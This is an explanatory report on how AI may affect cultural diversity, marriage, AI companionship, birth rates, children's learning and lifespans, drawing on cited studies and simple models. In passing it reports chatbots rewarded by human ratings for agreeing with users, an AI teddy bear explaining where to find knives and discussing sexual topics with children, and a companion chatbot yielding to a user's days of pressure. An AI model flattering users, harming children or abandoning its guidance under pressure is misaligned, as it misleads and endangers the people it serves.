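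*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) defines culture as information that people acquire from one another and that can affect what they do. A soup recipe, an accent and a belief about when to marry all qualify. Like species, culture evolves through variation, transmission and selection. Cooks in a village make the soup in different ways (variation), their children learn by watching them (transmission), and the tastier or cheaper recipes spread (selection).

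AI adds variation to culture when it produces something new. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, learned without studying any human games. In three days it played 4.9 million games against itself, rediscovering human strategies and developing better ones.

Chatbots affect how culture is passed on, since someone who asks one how to word a condolence letter is learning from it instead of from a relative or a book. They could help keep a dying language in use. But they handle languages with little written text badly, so a speaker of one who has a chatbot correct her prose may lose some of what made it distinctive.

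Recommendation systems affect selection by influencing what people come across, and therefore what they adopt. When Twitter suggested accounts to follow, users who were already popular gained most. People also select among AI outputs when they rate chatbots' answers. Developers train chatbots on these ratings, which can reward a chatbot for agreeing with its user.

Farrell and colleagues, who compare large models to print and markets, give AI a smaller part in this process. In their account, people supply the new ideas and values, and models summarise and rearrange them. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is indirectly learning from thousands of earlier applicants. This account fits chatbots better than AlphaGo Zero, which learned to play Go without using human games.

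The comparison also raises the old question of whether such systems make culture more uniform. The sociologist Max Weber feared that markets and bureaucracies would do so, while the philosopher John Stuart Mill thought trade would introduce people to other ways of life. Farrell and colleagues see both possibilities in large models. A model is most accurate about what is common in its training data, so it may favour the usual over the rare. But developers could build many models with different perspectives and have them debate one another.

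### A small model of convergence

Suppose everyone in a population has an opinion that a number can express, such as the best age to marry. Each year they all ask the same AI, which gives the population's average, and they move a fraction *s* of the way towards it. If *s* is 0.1 and the average is 30, after one year someone who said 20 says 21, and someone who said 40 says 39.

Everyone's distance from the average shrinks by a factor of 1 − *s*. Variance, the usual measure of spread, is the average of the squared distances, so it shrinks by (1 − *s*)². If *v* is this year's variance and *u* is the new variation that people add during the year, then

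next year's variance = (1 − *s*)²*v* + *u*.

If no new variation arises, 81% of the variance remains after one year and 12% after ten (0.81^10 ≈ 0.12). A pull that hardly anyone would notice in a year can therefore remove most differences of opinion within a decade.

The variance stops falling when people add as much each year as they lose, which happens at *v* = *u*/0.19 when *s* is 0.1. If they add 19% of the original variance every year, it stays at its original level. If they add 10%, it levels off at about 53% of the original.

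The result also depends on what the AI answers. If half the population used an AI that always said 25 and the other half used one that always said 35, opinions would converge within each half, but the halves would end up ten years apart. If everyone used the AI that said 25, opinions would become more alike and the average would drop from 30 to about 26.7 after a decade.

### Chatbots' words in human speech

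Early versions of ChatGPT used some words, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous", far more often than people did. Their spread in writing is weak evidence that people have adopted them, since people may have pasted in a chatbot's text. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues therefore studied speech in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024). A later version of the paper covers 824,634 podcast episodes up to April 2026, after a classifier removed those that sounded scripted. They compared each word with a combination of words that ChatGPT did not favour and that had followed the same trend before its release.

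Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" was 44% more common in science and technology podcasts than the comparison predicted. The increase was just over 30% in education and business podcasts, with no increase in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, though the evidence was strong for only 13 of them.

Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 people had noticed the pattern in its vocabulary.

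But the use of "delve" began to fall in mid-2024, and ended up 15% below the comparison in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in a sample of all kinds of podcast. By then people had learned to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have remained more common. People can evidently resist a chatbot's influence once they notice it, but a slight change in their opinions would be harder to notice than a conspicuous word. The podcasts were also all in English, and people may pick up a chatbot's vocabulary without picking up any beliefs.

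### Better stories that are more alike

AI reduces diversity most when it does all the writing. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a different person or a separate AI agent carry out each of six stages of writing a story: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. They measured how much stories written from the same prompt differed in meaning. The all-human stories scored 0.53 for diversity and the all-AI stories 0.19. Yet readers who did not know how the stories were written rated the all-AI stories more creative on average, at 5.10 out of 7 compared with 4.35 for the all-human ones.

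For one prompt, two separate chains of AI agents both wrote about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter. Of two chains of people, one wrote a happy story about an AI waking up and the other wrote about scientists who fear that one will.

Adding a person to an AI story-writing chain made the stories more varied. They were as creative as the all-AI stories when people wrote the plans, but less creative when people made the revisions. The AI was GPT-4 Turbo, which was old by 2026, so current models might do better or worse.

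The effect is much smaller when people write and AI only comments. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) analysed short essays by 247 people. Some wrote alone, some received comments of up to fifty words from one assistant (GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6), and some received them from both assistants in different roles. Essays written with help were better. The similarity between different writers' ideas averaged 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. One assistant made ideas slightly more alike, but the evidence that a second prevented this is weak. Kumar and colleagues excluded about 41% of recruits, probably because many were automated accounts.

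Most older studies found AI text less varied than human text. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites research from 2024 in which human essays added two to eight times as much to a collection's diversity as GPT-4 essays. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a similar result for 2,200 college admissions essays, where changing the model's prompts or settings did not eliminate the difference. It also notes that most of the studies it reviews compare text written entirely by AI with text written entirely by people. In the convergence model, *s* is close to 1 for a student who hands in a chatbot's essay and close to 0 for one who reads two lines of advice, so the overall effect depends on how many students do each.

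### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional Go players provide the best evidence that AI can make people more inventive. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a later program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Their moves had hardly improved in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, but improved sharply afterwards.

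One way to measure novelty in Go is to find the first move in each game that creates a sequence no earlier recorded game contains. As the records grow, this move should tend to come later, because players have already tried more sequences. But after AlphaGo, it began to come earlier.

The players did more than memorise the AI's moves. About 60% of their moves differed from the program's choice, and those improved too. Moves after the twentieth also improved, and by that point almost every game has reached a new sequence. Players also responded better when an opponent had just departed from the AI's preferred line and a memorised sequence would no longer help.

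Novelty is different from diversity, however. If all players abandon an old opening for the same new one, their games will be unlike earlier games but more like one another. AI seems to have changed how people play Go and chess and then reduced the variety of play. *PGD* (2022), an analysis of professional Go records, found that players increasingly made the moves AI preferred, mainly in the first fifty moves. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) cites research showing that professional openings changed rapidly after AlphaGo and then stabilised, and that players of board games converged on fewer patterns. In chess, *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that players who had received more AI feedback used a narrower range of openings as a group (a correlation of −0.59).

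Go players can also learn from AI more safely than most people can, because they lose games when they adopt a bad idea, and there is no comparable test for novels or wedding customs.

### What people keep and what they play

A new idea changes culture only if people keep it. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* describes an experiment in which people copied an AI's better but unintuitive solution, but later learners did not adopt it. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) reports a more lasting effect. Researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight participants. In half of the populations, the first generation included three machines. The machines' strategies could persist after the machines were gone if people rarely discovered them on their own but could easily learn them.

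In music, AI has affected what people upload much more than what they hear. By October 2026 the streaming service Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to its *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). These tracks made up only 1–3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent. If 85% of them were still fraudulent, genuine plays of AI music made up less than 0.5% of all streams.

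But Deezer labels AI tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations, so we can't tell how many people would listen to them if it didn't. A service that earned more from AI music might recommend it heavily. People talk to chatbots and AI companions directly and in private, so no service like Deezer decides what reaches them.

### Beliefs that become locked in

Chatbots learn from people, who also learn from chatbots. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) fear that this loop could make false or harmful beliefs permanent. Suppose a woman tells an AI her opinion, and the AI later includes it in a summary of what people think. If she takes the summary as independent confirmation, she becomes more confident in her opinion. The AI then learns from her confidence and passes it on to others.

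In their mathematical model, *N* − 1 people try to estimate some quantity. They collect evidence and consult one AI, but don't talk to one another. The AI gives each person's belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The group eventually finds the right answer if

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ ≤ 1.

Above that threshold, the group becomes confident in a wrong answer, no matter how much more evidence its members collect. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. A chatbot with a billion users could still stay below the threshold, because an AI that learns from more people may give each of them less weight. If it gives each of 100 people a weight of 1/100, the left side equals λ₂, and beliefs lock in only if people trust the AI more than themselves.

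Qiu and colleagues also had a language model play 100 people with opinions taken from Reddit, for example on whether population decline is good. These simulated people repeatedly consulted an AI adviser that had pooled their views. On all four questions tested, their opinions ended up close together near one extreme, though real people might be harder to sway.

The evidence from real conversations is mixed. Qiu and colleagues measured the diversity of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages from 837,989 conversations with OpenAI's models, recorded over a year. Diversity fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards when new versions of the models replaced old ones, as the hypothesis predicts. But when the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, the effect was statistically significant on only two of six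 measures. They call these results early-stage evidence. What people discuss with a chatbot is also only a rough guide to their beliefs.

### Values that drift

Robin Hanson worries that values will drift in a harmful direction with little to correct them. He argues that the world once had thousands of small cultures, and that those with harmful customs tended to shrink, lose wars or copy more successful neighbours. Now there are fewer distinct cultures, customs change faster, and wealth and peace allow even badly adapted societies to survive. One of his main examples is the fall in birth rates below replacement level. AI could weaken this selection further by making every society rich, and could make cultures more alike if everyone consulted the same few models.

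Survival is a poor test of values, though, since a society can also grow by conquering and enslaving its neighbours. People also select customs by arguing about them, and they can abandon a bad one before it destroys their society. Hanson's worry is strongest for customs that cause harm over several generations, because by then few people remember the alternative. Longer lives might slow this drift, since much social change happens as younger generations replace older ones.

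Some people who think about AI safety expect values to become far easier to change. Their argument assumes superintelligent AI and very rapid progress in biology, so it applies under compressed progress, not slow diffusion. Today's values are partly genetic, and the genetic part is similar everywhere and changes very slowly, which limits how far culture can move. Highly persuasive media, new drugs, brain implants and genetic engineering could remove that limit. An AI that faithfully served people's wishes would then help them change those wishes and then serve the new ones.

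Suppose one generation removes jealousy because it makes people miserable. The next generation, which has never felt jealous, sees little point in lasting partnerships and removes the desire for them. A third decides that grief is useless and removes it too. Each generation approves of its own change, but the first would have been horrified by the result.

Critics reply that an AI this capable would foresee the outcome, and that if it understood human values, it would prevent it. But to do so, the AI would have to put an earlier generation's values above those of living people, which risks locking the earlier values in. For example, an AI that permanently protected the dominant values of 1700 would have protected slavery.

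### Telling drift from lock-in

In the convergence model, the pull towards an AI's answer can either lock opinions in or leave them free to drift, depending on whether that answer changes with public opinion. Suppose everyone agrees with the AI about the best age to marry, until some event raises people's answers by ten years. If the AI keeps giving its old answer, and *s* is again 0.1, only three and a half years of the increase will be left after a decade. If developers keep retraining the AI on current opinion, its answer will rise too, and the whole increase will remain. A retrained AI still makes its users' opinions more alike, but it does not stop them from drifting.

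One way to test whether AI locks in values or encourages drift is to follow users after their opinions shift. If AI locks in values, heavy users should return to their old views sooner than light users, and new evidence should affect them less. If it encourages drift, heavy users' views should keep moving in directions that neither evidence nor argument explains. The Swedish-led work that predicted American moral opinion from the arguments on each side could provide a baseline. A loss of diversity could accompany either lock-in or drift, so it would not distinguish them.

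Heavy and light users differ in many other ways, so a better test would randomly assign people to AI models that behave differently. Qiu and colleagues suggest doing this with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies. But such an experiment might have to run for years to detect a change in values.

AI also makes culture harder to measure. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) describe AI as both reflecting culture and changing it. Researchers use language models to map a society's ideas, but similar models now write some of the text those researchers study. Guilbeault and colleagues argue that the more precisely these models describe a culture, the less able they are to predict where it is going. Face-to-face surveys and recordings of unscripted speech partly avoid the problem of machine-written text, especially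 if they began before ChatGPT's release in 2022 and so include a period without chatbots.

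## What could AI do to partnership, parenthood and friendship?

AI could change family life without changing anyone's values, by changing what people gain from living together. Economists treat marriage as a partnership for producing and consuming things jointly. *The gains from marriage* (Browning, Chiappori and Weiss, 2010) includes companionship and children among those things.

Becker, Landes and Michael (1977) worked out in *An Economic Analysis of Marital Instability* that if partners can compensate each other freely, they part only when they expect to have more in total apart than together. Suppose a couple's life together is worth 100 units, and life apart would be worth 40 to each partner. They would have 80 in total apart, so staying together gives them 20 more. If AI companionship and household help raise the value of life apart to 55 each, the total rises to 110, and the couple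 would gain 10 by parting.

If only the wife's option rises, from 40 to 55, the couple still has 5 more together than apart, so they stay together. But she will now leave unless she gets at least 55 of the 100, so her husband can get at most 45, down from 60. Better outside options can therefore change who does the cooking even if the couple stays together.

Bad luck is also more likely to end a marriage with a small surplus. Becker and colleagues think most divorces happen because a marriage turns out worse than the couple expected. A disappointment worth 15 would wipe out a surplus of 5 but not a surplus of 20. People who expect to part are also reluctant to have children, and a childless couple has less to lose by parting.

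AI could instead make life together more valuable. If it took over the laundry, the tax return and the night-time care of a parent with dementia, a couple might have more time for each other and less to argue about. A joint value of 130 would restore the surplus of 20 even if each partner's outside option were worth 55. But single people could use the same help, so it strengthens a partnership only if it adds more to the couple's life together than to their two lives apart combined. This is most likely in a home with small children. Help with housework also weakens an old reason for marrying, that one partner can earn while the other runs the house. Under slow diffusion, AI can offer company and advice long before robots do much housework, so outside options may improve before life together does.

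### When leaving becomes easier

Past changes in law and income show that the model is at least partly right. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (2006), Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers studied American states that began letting one spouse divorce without the other's consent. Domestic violence fell by about 30%. Some violent marriages ended, and some spouses probably behaved better once their partners could leave.

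*Fortunate Families?* (2023), by David Cesarini, Erik Lindqvist and colleagues, found that Swedish men who won large lottery prizes became more likely to marry and less likely to divorce, while women who won became more likely to divorce in the short run. An income from AI profits might likewise help some couples stay together and others separate.

In the United States, Massimo Anelli, Osea Giuntella and Luca Stella found fewer new marriages, more cohabitation and more divorce in regions where industry had adopted more robots. They suggest that men whose job prospects had worsened were less willing or able to commit. AI could have similar effects if it spreads slowly and some workers lose ground while others prosper.

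A good wage makes it easier to live without a partner than an AI companion does, since the companion can't pay half the rent or collect a child from school. People can also have an AI companion and a human partner at the same time. *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married, and found that 15% regularly used a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner. Half of these users wished their human partner behaved more like the AI, and 69% thought it important that their partner not learn the full extent of their use.

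Users' relationships were less stable, but the survey was done at a single point in time, so unhappy partners may have been more likely to turn to AI. The two institutes that published it exist partly to promote marriage, and they call AI romance "counterfeit", though they acknowledge that it is unclear which caused which.

### How many people use AI for company

Estimates of how many people use AI for companionship vary widely because surveys ask about different things. In February 2026, 10% of American adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). One in five adults under 30 used them for emotional support. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* reports that by May, 35% had tried a companion app, but only 8% called themselves frequent users.

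Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 27% of adult internet users use AI companions, but this includes people who use a chatbot to amuse themselves. Only 20% of that group had turned to AI when lonely, and 9% had used it for romantic chat. Those shares equal about 5% and 2% of adult internet users, close to Pew's figure for companionship.

Pew Research Center (2026) found that in autumn 2025, 16% of American teenagers had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Common Sense Media's 2025 survey found that nearly three-quarters of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once, a much looser measure. In Britain, a third of adults in a representative sample had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily.

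### What the trials found

Talking to an AI can relieve loneliness for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that a short conversation with a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking with another person, and more than watching videos. In another study, which lasted a week, users felt less lonely after their conversations.

Longer trials are less encouraging. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, who asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they chose. On average, participants ended the trial slightly less lonely but socialising slightly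 less. Every group used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

Participants who talked to ChatGPT for longer ended up lonelier and saw less of other people, even after allowing for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. But they chose how long to talk, so growing loneliness could have led to longer use. For example, someone whose friend moved away in the second week might have become lonelier and used the chatbot more as a result.

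In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal activity to create five versions, whose manner ranged from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. Attachment grew over the same period, with people becoming sadder about conversations ending, especially with the warm versions.

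About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more showed this pattern. Yet warmth made no measurable difference to emotional health, loneliness or social connection. A smaller trial, summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games daily for 21 days. It also found no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming.

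The longest of these studies, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), lasted about a year. It surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with invented personalities, and surveyed 439 of them again. People who used chatbots more at the second survey spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being, but the links were weak. One standard deviation more chatbot use was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and that difference in time was associated with only about 0.02 standard deviations lower well-being.

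The second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time, so it can't show which changed first. It also lacks data from the 63% of original participants who didn't return. About a quarter of those who did return had stopped using chatbots, which suggests that many AI attachments are temporary.

Together, these studies suggest that a few minutes a day with a chatbot is unlikely to greatly help or harm most adults within a month. They provide very little evidence about marriage. When Becker and colleagues wrote, American marriages that ended in divorce typically lasted about seven years, and no trial has followed couples for anywhere near that long. No trial has tested how friendships change when a whole social circle uses AI companions.

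### What users value and what critics fear

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, interviewed 16 people who had begun romances with AI as young adults. Most thought the relationship had done them good. One woman called it a test run that gave her the confidence to make friends when she started college. Another learned to tell a boyfriend straight away when she was upset instead of letting her anger build up. In the partnership model, skills like these raise the value of a future life with someone.

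Other participants described the opposite. One was now less interested in talking to her boyfriend, and another found it harder to comfort people after months of having her own feelings validated. A third felt she had already experienced an ideal love and could accept a loveless arranged marriage. Chen and Hiniker recruited mainly from online communities about AI companions, so people who had quickly lost interest were probably under-represented.

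Some users have few alternatives. One respondent to the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey was isolated by poor health and relied on AI for company. Another called it "my only real buddy that won't betray me". A third said that giving to others is an important part of a real relationship, and that this is missing with AI because it gets no self-worth from how its user feels about it.

The sociologist Aneesh Aneesh (2026) similarly argues that people learned kindness and politeness in families, where obligations were strong and memories long, and that companions which never resist their users "may deepen the isolation they soothe". His argument is about change over generations, so the short trials cannot test it. *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that in June 2026, 39% of American adults thought chatbots did more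 to hurt than help people who used them for loneliness, while 19% thought the opposite.

The company that runs an AI companion is also a party to the relationship. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) points out that the company can rewrite an AI spouse's personality, read the couple's private conversations or end the marriage, which no company can do when the spouse is human. A firm selling companionship earns more when its users find it hard to leave. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants argued with her companion after a safety update made it refuse intimate conversation. The companion replied that it couldn't promise to stay the same, because the company could change it at any time.

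### Friends who stop asking for favours

Friendships often grow out of small requests, such as help with a form or advice about a difficult boss. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Heart & Soul*, Julia Freeland Fisher, who studies human connection at the Clayton Christensen Institute, warns of AI help that "outcompetes human help". Someone who asks a chatbot gets a quick answer without bothering a friend, but the friend then has one less reason to call.

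Zhang and colleagues add that when one person withdraws, others lose company too. Suppose five friends play cards whenever at least four can come. If each comes 90% of the time, independently of the others, they play on 92% of evenings. If AI companions make staying in a little more attractive and each friend comes 70% of the time, they play on only 53%. Each person's attendance falls by about a fifth, but the number of games falls by more than two-fifths. A trial that gives chatbots to people who don't know each other would miss this effect.

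### California's law on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, was among the first laws on companion chatbots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think they were talking to a human. They must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. It must also take steps to prevent sexually explicit content for these users. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. New York requires similar reminders for adults too.

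Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He feared it would amount to a ban on minors using any companion chatbot. Character.AI went further than either state required and stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025.

Reminders that a chatbot is an AI correct a false belief that most attached users don't hold. The participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial knew they were talking to an AI, and 44% still chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it. Several people told Chen and Hiniker that reminders hurt. One user's companion kept telling her to love someone in the real world, and she persisted for several days until it agreed to a relationship. The rules on suicide address a more serious danger and have a clearer purpose. To reduce attachment itself,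 regulators would probably have to look at how warm companies make their chatbots. Kirk and colleagues found that moderate warmth produced the strongest attachment, and that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level.

### Why birth rates are falling, and what AI might do

About two-thirds of people live in countries where women have fewer than 2.1 children on average, roughly the number needed to keep a population stable without migration. South Korea's rate fell to 0.72 in 2023. Over the long run, fertility has fallen as women gained schooling, better-paid work and contraception, and as fewer children died young. The decline since about 2008 is harder to explain. In *The Puzzle of Falling US Birth Rates since the Great Recession* (2022), Melissa Kearney, Phillip Levine and Luke Pardue tested possible causes such as rents, childcare costs and student debt.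 They found that none explained much of the American decline, and they suspect that younger generations have different priorities.

AI could affect how much time children take. Danish mothers' earnings fall about 20% behind fathers' in the long run, according to Henrik Kleven, Camille Landais and Jakob Søgaard. Matthias Doepke and Fabian Kindermann found in *Bargaining over Babies* (2019) that European couples rarely have a child unless both partners want one, and that women are more often the ones who object in countries where they do most of the childcare. Their model implies that relieving mothers of childcare raises births more than a general subsidy does. AI that shortened a mother's evening chores might therefore raise births more than a cheque of equal value to the household.

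Cheaper tutoring may raise birth rates less than expected. South Korean parents spend heavily on private lessons, partly to keep their children ahead of other people's. Seongeun Kim, Michèle Tertilt and Minchul Yum estimate that fertility there would be 28% higher without this competition. If every child had an excellent AI tutor, none would move up the rankings as a result, and parents might pay for some other advantage instead.

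Job insecurity could reduce births. Emilia Del Bono, Andrea Weber and Rudolf Winter-Ebmer reported in 2012 that women who lost their jobs when Austrian firms closed or made mass redundancies had 5–10% fewer children over the next three to six years. The effect was mainly among white-collar women, and AI can already do much of that kind of work. If AI spreads slowly, this may be the first way it affects births. In American regions with more robots, however, total births did not change, because a rise in births outside marriage offset the fall in births within it.

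If AI fully replaced human workers, the conflict between children and careers would disappear, because hardly anyone would have a career to interrupt. Whether people then had more children would depend partly on whether they had a secure income. The Swedish lottery is a rough guide to the effect of income. Men who won had more children, but women who won did not. No society has yet removed the conflict between children and careers for everyone at once.

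AI companions could also reduce births by keeping people single. In Finland, changes in how often people formed or left couples accounted for only about a quarter of the fall in first births after 2010, according to Julia Hellstrand and colleagues. The rest came from couples not having children. The effect could be larger in South Korea, where few unmarried people become parents. AI might also change how many children people think is normal, as soap operas did in Brazil, but nobody has measured what chatbots convey about family size.

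### Learning language, manners and beliefs from a machine

Children learn to talk mainly from people who respond to them. In a 2003 experiment by Patricia Kuhl and colleagues, nine-month-old American babies learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds when a speaker visited them but not when they were played recordings of her. *Skype Me!* (2014), by Sarah Roseberry, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff, found that two-year-olds could learn new verbs over a live video call but not from a recording of someone else's call. Response seems to matter more than physical presence, so a machine that answers children might help them learn to talk in a way that television did not.

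Ying Xu and colleagues (2022) had 117 children aged three to six listen to a story read by an adult or a smart speaker, with or without questions along the way. The questions improved children's understanding, and the speaker's questions worked about as well as the adult's. The experiment tested only one story, so it cannot show what happens if a machine replaces years of bedtime reading. A speaker may greatly help a child whose parents work nights, but it may be a loss for a child whose parents would otherwise have read to her.

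Children can pick up manners from machines and use them with people, but they are selective about whom they use them with. Hiniker and colleagues (2021) had an on-screen character teach 22 children aged five to ten to say "bungo" when it spoke too slowly. When a parent later spoke slowly, about two-thirds of the children tried the word, often as a joke, but fewer than one in five used it with a researcher they hardly knew. Parents may therefore be underestimating their children if they worry that a child who orders a smart speaker about will do the same to a teacher. Learning to wait is harder with AI, because it is never tired or busy and never needs a turn.

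Children's beliefs may be more vulnerable. Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues (2018) asked children aged seven to nine which of several lines matched another in length. Alone, the children got 87% right. When three small robots gave the same wrong answer first, the children's score fell to 75%, and about three-quarters of their mistakes matched the robots'. Adults in the same experiment did not follow the robots. Judging a line's length differs from deciding whether God exists or whether a grandmother's politics are wicked, but a child is even less able to check the answers to those questions.

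Children have always got some of their beliefs from outside the home, from teachers, friends and television. With AI, millions of children might put their private questions to the same few models, which would make their opinions more alike, as the convergence model describes. AI could also show other views to a child whose family tells her that girls don't need school. Parents will disagree about which of these effects to fear, and a company that sells to all of them will have to decide how its product answers children's questions.

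AI toys bring the problem to children too young to use a chatbot by themselves. In late 2025 the consumer group US PIRG tested several of them. A teddy bear called Kumma, which ran on an OpenAI model, explained where to find knives and how to light matches, and discussed sexual topics in long conversations. OpenAI cut off the manufacturer's access. Better filters can prevent much of this, but parents still have less control than they do over books, because they can read a book before giving it to a child but can't review a toy's conversations in advance.

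## What would much longer and healthier lives do to society?

Family life also depends on how long people live. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, forecast in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He expects this progress to cure or prevent most diseases and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. Lifeboat Foundation's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* (2025) quotes him telling an audience at Davos that this doubling was "not at all crazy".

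Amodei imagines AI as a biologist that designs and runs experiments as well as analysing their results. He thinks more than half of biology's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and that better researchers could make many of these sooner. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Amodei thinks AI could make such discoveries ten times as fast, but doubts it could make them a hundred times as fast, because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

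### Why people may not live to 150

Amodei's figure of 150 years would continue the trend of the twentieth century, when life expectancy nearly doubled from about 40 to 75. But most of that gain came from preventing deaths in childhood, and extending old age is harder. An adult's risk of dying roughly doubles every eight years, so halving the risk at every age adds only about eight years to a typical life. Adding seventy years would take almost nine halvings, to about 1/430 of the present risk.

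People would probably reach 150 only if medicine slowed ageing itself, because curing one disease after another is unlikely to add enough years. Amodei acknowledges the difference and points to drugs that extend rats' maximum lifespan by 25–50%. The same proportional gain would extend an 80-year human life to 100–120 years. S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues found in 2024 that gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990 in the longest-lived countries. They judged radical life extension implausible this century unless researchers can slow ageing, which Amodei expects AI to help them do.

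New drugs also have to pass trials. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI had discovered or designed. The closest to approval was zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) says a decision is expected in mid-March 2027. However, a senior researcher at the company that discovered the pill rejects the label "first AI-approved drug".

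Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, fits the label better because AI chose both the protein it blocks and the molecule that blocks it. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 ml on the highest dose and fell by 20 ml on a placebo. A larger trial of about 320 patients began in September 2026, and its main results are due around October 2029. Designing the molecule faster with AI does not shorten this trial, because each patient takes the drug or a placebo for a year.

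According to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026), AI-discovered drugs have done better than others in the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, but that advantage may not last. One such drug, for the nerve disease ALS, has already failed at an early stage.

Amodei replies that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works five times as well needs only a twenty-fifth as many. But testing even a very effective drug against ageing would take decades if researchers had to wait for people to die. To get results sooner, they would need a measure of ageing, such as a blood test, that reliably predicts how long people will live. Amodei thinks this may be the most important missing tool, and concedes that we might double the human lifespan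 without knowing it for some time.

Even after a treatment exists, many people could wait years to get it. Effective drug combinations for HIV existed by 1996, yet in 2003 only about 2% of the people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed them were taking them.

Under slow diffusion, lifespans would change much less. Brookings' *Coping with Methuselah* cites an official American projection in which death rates fall by 0.6% a year and people born in 2030 live to just over 84 on average. If death rates fell by 2% a year instead, people born that year would live to 104 on average.

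### How the population would change

Suppose a country has a million births a year and everyone dies at exactly the same age, *L*. There are then a million people of every age below *L*, so

population = *L* million

median age = *L*/2

share under 20 = 20/*L*

share replaced each decade = 10/*L*.

Raising the lifespan *L* from 80 to 150 years multiplies the population by about 1.9 and raises the median age from 40 to 75. The share of people under 20 falls from 25% to 13%, and the share replaced each decade falls from 12.5% to 6.7%.

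Low fertility makes the population even older. If women have 1.4 children on average, each generation is about two-thirds the size of the one before. The table assumes 30 years between generations.

| | Steady births, death at 80 | Steady births, death at 150 | Low fertility, death at 80 | Low fertility, death at 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median age | 40 | 75 | 50 | 108 |
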